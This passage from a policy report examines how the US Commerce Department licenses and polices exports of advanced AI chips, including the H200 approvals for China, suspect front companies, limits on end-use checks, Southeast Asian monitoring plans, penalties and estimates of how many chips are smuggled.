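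| Foreign customs data | Arrivals and onward shipments | The foreign government decides whether to share it |

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur gets a licence for 500 servers it says it will install in Johor. Export filings show that 500 left the United States. Malaysian customs data might then show 300 leaving for Hong Kong a week after they arrived, and an American bank might have reported a large payment to the company from Shenzhen. Either fact could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify an urgent inspection.

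BIS has to ask FinCEN for the bank's report and the Malaysian government for the customs data, so it usually combines these records only when it already suspects someone. Before November 2026, it would not have had a licence application either, because an ordinary Malaysian company didn't need a licence.

### How an application becomes a licence

The exporter applies through BIS's online system and names the buyer, the companies that will handle the goods, the end user, the items and their value. The Department of Commerce decides together with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, those three departments have 30 days to give their views, and the whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the exporter to answer questions. More senior committees settle disagreements.

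Officials review a license application under a policy that depends on the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the sale unless the exporter gives them an unusually good reason to approve it. Under a presumption of approval, they need a reason to refuse it. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of the sale. They can approve the application (usually with conditions), refuse it, or return it without a decision.

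Refusals are fairly rare. Zonebourse's *Les États-Unis ont approuvé 192 licences d'exportation pour des entreprises chinoises* reports that the US government decided 242 applications involving blacklisted Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022, approving 192, refusing 19 and returning 31. The low refusal rate is only limited evidence of leniency, because exporters mostly apply for licences they expect to get. BIS also pointed out that licences usually last four years and that exporters leave many of them partly unused.

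Licensing delays have also become a problem. *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall*, a Tom's Hardware article citing Bloomberg, reports that BIS lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff and that chip approvals were taking months. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, reportedly insisted on examining nearly every application himself.

BIS can visit the buyer before it decides on a licence, which it calls a pre-licence check, or look for the goods after delivery, which it calls a post-shipment verification. Both are end-use checks.

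### The conditions on H200 chips for China

The H200 licences are the best available test of this system because the government decided to let powerful chips into China and relied on conditions to limit their use. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must make several certifications to qualify for this review.

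| Condition | Where the evidence comes from | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Exports to China have at most half the total TPP of the same chips shipped to US customers | Exporter's sales records | Audit in the United States |
| An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment | Laboratory | Its certificate, before export |
| No military users, weapons work or listed companies, including by remote access | Exporter and Chinese buyer | Intelligence, or the buyer's customer accounts |
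| The buyer has KYC procedures | Chinese buyer | Reading the description, which doesn't show whether the buyer follows it |
| The exporter lists remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Chinese buyer | The buyer's customer accounts |
| A buyer that rents out the chips doesn't pass models trained on them to undisclosed users | Chinese buyer | Hardly at all, since a model is a file that anyone with access can copy |

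BIS promises to "routinely confirm" the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It can check the sales figures and laboratory tests well without leaving the United States, but it mostly has to rely on the Chinese buyer, whose honesty is in doubt, to confirm the rest.

The Institute for Security and Technology describes the licences as restricting resale. The published rule has no separate clause on resale, but the general rules treat a resale within China as an in-country transfer. The buyer needs a separate licence for it, and BIS still reviews those applications with a presumption of denial.

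The rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. Tencent therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Johor, although American inspectors could visit the Johor site much more easily.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. An exporter could not investigate a Chinese cloud company's customers in that time, though it may be enough to fill in a form.

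### What the government approved

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing figures on 19 November 2026, using a power under the export control law. Exporters had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

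The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These 272,000 chips make up 31 percent of the total, and all four buyers are on a Pentagon list of companies that it says have ties to the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether there had been any serious security review. Reviewers clearly did not treat the Pentagon's judgement as decisive, but the approvals may have complied with the January rule, because being on the list does not by itself make a company a "military end user" under the export rules.

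Chips approved for export are not always delivered. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that in May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none, because Beijing had told its technology firms to pause their orders. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July there had been "very few shipments" compared with the licences. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

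*Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) conflicts with this. It attributes to The New York Times a figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. At roughly $35,000 a chip, the price implied by the H100 servers in the Lui indictment, they would be worth about $21 billion. Yet H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July. The figures are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales to China. BIS should be able to settle the question from export filings, because H200s bound for China must pass through the United States for testing and every shipment from there requires a filing.

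### The company with the empty office

The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes New Matrix, a Beijing company that the Commerce Department cleared to handle H200s. Reporters found its listed office empty. The building's directory didn't include the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

New Matrix had approval to assemble chips into servers for other customers, whose names are not public. Corporate records connect its main owners to Wise Road, a private equity firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The newspaper had already found a deserted office at the address of Maginfra, another approved assembler. Analysts believe Maginfra is an offshoot of Inspur, which is also on the Entity List.

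The empty office is weaker evidence than it seems, because New Matrix moved its registered address there in autumn 2026, after the approval, and a company that assembles servers might do the work elsewhere. But a reviewer who checked the earlier address would have found a compound where thousands of firms are registered on paper. The company was also less than a year and a half old, named no staff on its website and had owners with ties to a listed firm. BIS tells exporters to treat signs much like these as red flags and to resolve them before shipping.

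BIS says it reviews all applications thoroughly, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the *NYT* investigation. BIS may have had evidence that reporters lacked, such as the address of a working factory or the names of the final customers. Because applications are confidential, outsiders can't tell a careful approval based on private evidence from a careless one.

### Why BIS can't easily check end use in China

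China's Ministry of Commerce arranges American officials' visits to Chinese data centres and its own officials attend them, so the buyer has notice and Beijing can delay. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government obstructs a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can start moving the buyer to the Entity List. This gives Beijing a reason to cooperate if the buyer needs more American goods, but it doesn't affect chips already delivered.

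A visit would mainly confirm that the chips are there. Tencent, for example, runs its own services and also rents computing power to other companies. An inspector would need Tencent's accounts to find out whether a military institute was among those customers. Chinese data law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a buyer that answered all of BIS's questions might be punished there.

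The Institute for Security and Technology says that buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real beneficiary behind shell companies. China also deliberately shares technology between civilian companies and the armed forces, so the same model may serve both. Location tracking would not help much, since a chip could move from an approved company to an army laboratory without leaving Beijing.

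BIS's remaining leverage is the threat to refuse the next licence, which is weak when Beijing is holding back imports. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that China made some approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30. It also warns that every new monitoring condition makes American chips look riskier to Chinese security officials and gives them another reason to prefer domestic ones.

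### Licences for five more countries

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not any Chinese company is involved. BIS judges each application by its effect on American security, the strength of the country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. A&O Shearman notes that applications for some other controlled destinations start from a presumption of approval. Saudi Arabia is one of them, so an application for a data centre in Riyadh now gets a more favourable review than one for a data centre in Singapore.

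Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule have 30 days, until 19 December, to arrive without a new licence.

The exemption for companies with American headquarters or parents requires the exporter to file monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, each report must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month, so the first should have reached BIS by 1 December. They don't have to include serial numbers, so BIS would know, for example, that 500 servers went to an American company's site in Johor, but couldn't identify the individual servers from the report.

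The exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, and ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor were both American companies. A smuggler could set up another American company and claim the exemption. If BIS read the monthly reports promptly, it would at least see the name of an unknown company that suddenly received thousands of chips.

Large American cloud companies will probably gain from the US chip curbs. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand in Malaysia to shift towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. They see little immediate harm to Malaysian builders, whose clients include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. One analyst expects chip orders for sites already under construction to hold up for six to twelve months.

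Suppliers reacted within days. After pausing server shipments to Southeast Asia, Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide. According to The Korea Times, the company is also hiring three compliance and security officers who will report directly to Jensen Huang.

Nvidia had earlier tried a milder limit, telling cloud partners to keep Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That would keep a new data centre just below the 50 percent test in BIS's older control, but not necessarily below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. Chinese companies renting 49 percent of a site with 2,000 H100s would have access to about 15.5 million TPP.

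### What Malaysia and Singapore do themselves

Malaysia has controlled the export and transit of American AI chips since 2025, and in November 2026 it announced plans to monitor the data centres that use them. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said operators would have to disclose how much electricity they use, how many GPUs they import, where their sites are and who runs them. Fifty-five of the 117 approved data centre projects are operating.

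The plan has since narrowed to GPUs that American rules control, and the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to present a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, well after the February deadline for operators to get American licences.

A regulator can use electricity data to spot a large gap between declared and installed chips, but not to count chips precisely. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips don't always draw their rated power and that servers, cooling and networks differ. Servers drawing 10 megawatts could contain about 5,600 chips if they are eight-chip B200 servers running at their full 14.3 kilowatts, or about 13,000 if they are eight-chip H100 servers running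 at 60 percent of their full 10.2 kilowatts. The regulator could still catch a company that had imported 5,000 chips and was using only enough power for 500, though it would have to check whether the rest were waiting to be installed.

Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity they reserve and don't use. The government wants to stop companies from hoarding capacity, but the charge would also make it more expensive for a front company to reserve power as evidence of a data centre it doesn't intend to run.

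Malaysian law limits how far the authorities can act on American rules. According to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari said on 12 November that he couldn't see which law would justify investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, if it had bought the chips for its own data centres. Six days later, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating the company. Johari has said that some tenants imported GPUs and re-exported them, but that Malaysia has received no evidence that this broke American rules. He wants to see the shipping manifests first. American officials may have evidence he needs, and they need customs records that he controls.

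Singapore takes a similar position on American rules, though its officials joined American officials in 2025 to inspect Megaspeed's premises. Under the November rule, the US Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In 2025 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The officers and colleagues who travel from the United States complete somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to chemicals. If a tenth of those checks concerned AI chips, BIS would visit about 100 AI chip sites a year worldwide. Malaysia alone has 55 working data centres, although many of them may hold no controlled chips.

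In January 2026, Congress was about to raise BIS's annual budget from $191 million to $235 million, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The new total covers licensing and enforcement for every controlled technology, and is less than a tenth of what OBON allegedly spent on servers. The increase may not shorten the licensing queue soon, because BIS has to replace experienced licensing officers while the five-country requirement brings in new applications.

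### Penalties, disclosure and the Entity List

A wilful violation of the export rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without proving that the exporter knew anything. The maximum for each violation is roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 20 H100 servers at $282,000 each, that would be:

2 × 20 × $282,000 = $11.28 million

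BIS's guidelines roughly halve the base penalty for a company that reports its own violation, and BIS treats a deliberate decision not to report as a reason to increase the penalty. The company first sends a short notice, then has 180 days to complete its account. Self-reporting appeals most to companies that BIS would probably catch anyway. Because there are so few checks, an operator that has rented chips to a Chinese customer for years may think it safer to say nothing.

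Fines also have little effect on a shell company with no assets. BIS can instead bar a company from taking part in American exports, or add it to the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides who goes on the list. The committee needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens American security or foreign policy, a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

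The committee can still be slow. When Commerce listed Megaspeed in November 2026, the authorities had been investigating it for more than two years, according to Reuters. Listing a company early may prompt it to destroy records and move its business elsewhere, which could ruin a criminal case, but waiting allows more chips to reach it. BIS could limit those shipments in the meantime by quietly telling suppliers that a particular sale needs a licence, as its rules allow.

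The list also covers only the names on it. If New Matrix is a front for Wise Road's associates, its owners got around the 2024 listing by founding a new company. Reviewers should be able to catch this because the new company also needs a licence, but they have to check who owns it.

### Registries, auditors and reporting duties

Most proposals for improving enforcement are meant to give BIS better information without requiring it to hire an inspector for every data centre, but they differ in who would have to pay.

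| Proposal | Who does the work | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Sellers enter each chip, owners report each move | Government builds it, owners keep it current | Smugglers don't report their moves |
| Accredited private auditors | Auditors visit sites and examine KYC files | Exporters or data centres, through fees | The auditor may want to please the client |
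| Reporting duties | Exporters, cloud providers or banks send regular reports | The reporting companies, then BIS staff who read them | A false report can look complete |

A registry would be cheap at the point of sale, since builders already record serial numbers. The expense would come later, when data centres had to report every resale, repair and move, perhaps for five years. Inspectors would get a list of chips that the operator didn't write, and BIS could choose serial numbers at random for a visit or a return request. If inspectors found an H100 in Shanghai, they could identify its last registered owner without needing four companies in four countries to cooperate. Securing the registry would also cost money, because it would contain commercially valuable information about who owns how much computing power.

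Auditors are a better answer to the shortage of inspectors. Suppose a visit costs $30,000, including travel and staff time. That is 0.06 percent of the price of a $50 million order, but 1.7 percent of the price of four servers at $435,000 each, which may cancel the seller's profit. Requiring a visit for every order would therefore hurt small buyers most, so BIS could limit the requirement to large orders or pay for visits on small ones.

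The choice of auditor matters more than the fee. In the Super Micro case, a defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a fund that all exporters contribute to, although exporters would then subsidise checks on their competitors' customers.

Reporting duties are the quickest to introduce, as the monthly reports for American companies show. They put little burden on a large exporter with compliance software but more on a small reseller. They also create work for BIS, which has to compare the reports with other records before they are useful. Of these proposals, a registry seems the best place to start, because it would help both auditors and BIS's own inspectors.

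Some members of Congress would rather have a say in licensing itself. According to Axios, Mast's AI Overwatch Act would force the administration to tell lawmakers in advance about AI chip sales to countries such as China, and Congress could then block them. Under the bill, lawmakers would have learned of the H200 approvals before the chips shipped, but exporters would have faced more delay. The bill would not help with chips exported without a license application.

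### Estimates of smuggled chips

No government publishes a count of diverted chips, so the public estimates come from researchers. Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI added up allegations to reach a total of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

These methods fail in different ways. Extrapolation requires guessing what share of smuggling has been discovered. If journalists and prosecutors have found 20,000 chips and that is half of the total, smugglers moved 40,000. If it is a tenth, they moved 200,000, and we can't tell from the known cases which is right. Adding up allegations doesn't require that guess, but it misses every scheme that nobody has noticed and includes accusations that may be false. Counting chips missing from inventories may include some that are sitting in a warehouse.

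The units also differ. Grunewald and Fist count chips, while Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents. One B200 equals about 2.3 H100s by TPP, so a total in H100 equivalents can be much larger than the number of chips.

New cases can suddenly change estimates like Grunewald and Fist's, which they published before prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. OBON's purchases would have contained about 46,000 chips at the prices estimated earlier. If all were B200s and went to China, which is the most the allegations could support, this one buyer would account for about 105,000 H100 equivalents.

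Even an accurate count of smuggled chips would not show how well exporters screen their customers, because nobody counts the smugglers they turn away. Suppose exporters refused orders for 50,000 chips in 2024 that would otherwise have gone to China. Screening stopped 83 percent of the attempted diversion if smugglers still got 10,000 chips, but 14 percent if they got 300,000. The records of refused orders are in company files, and many of those orders will have come from honest buyers.

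Smuggling might also fall for reasons other than screening. Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia instead, and since 2026 some of them have been able to buy H200s with a licence. Researchers don't have the data to separate these effects from the effect of better checks by exporters.

BIS's own inspections don't show what share of all exported chips is missing, because BIS tends to visit sites it already suspects. A random sample would be more useful. If BIS had a registry of exported servers, drew 300 from it at random and failed to find 15, it could estimate that about 5 percent were missing, with a range of roughly 3 to 8 percent. Repeating this each year would show whether the share was rising or falling. Sampling would still miss servers that smugglers sold to China before anyone registered them, and inspectors would have to spend time at sites where they have no reason to expect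 trouble.
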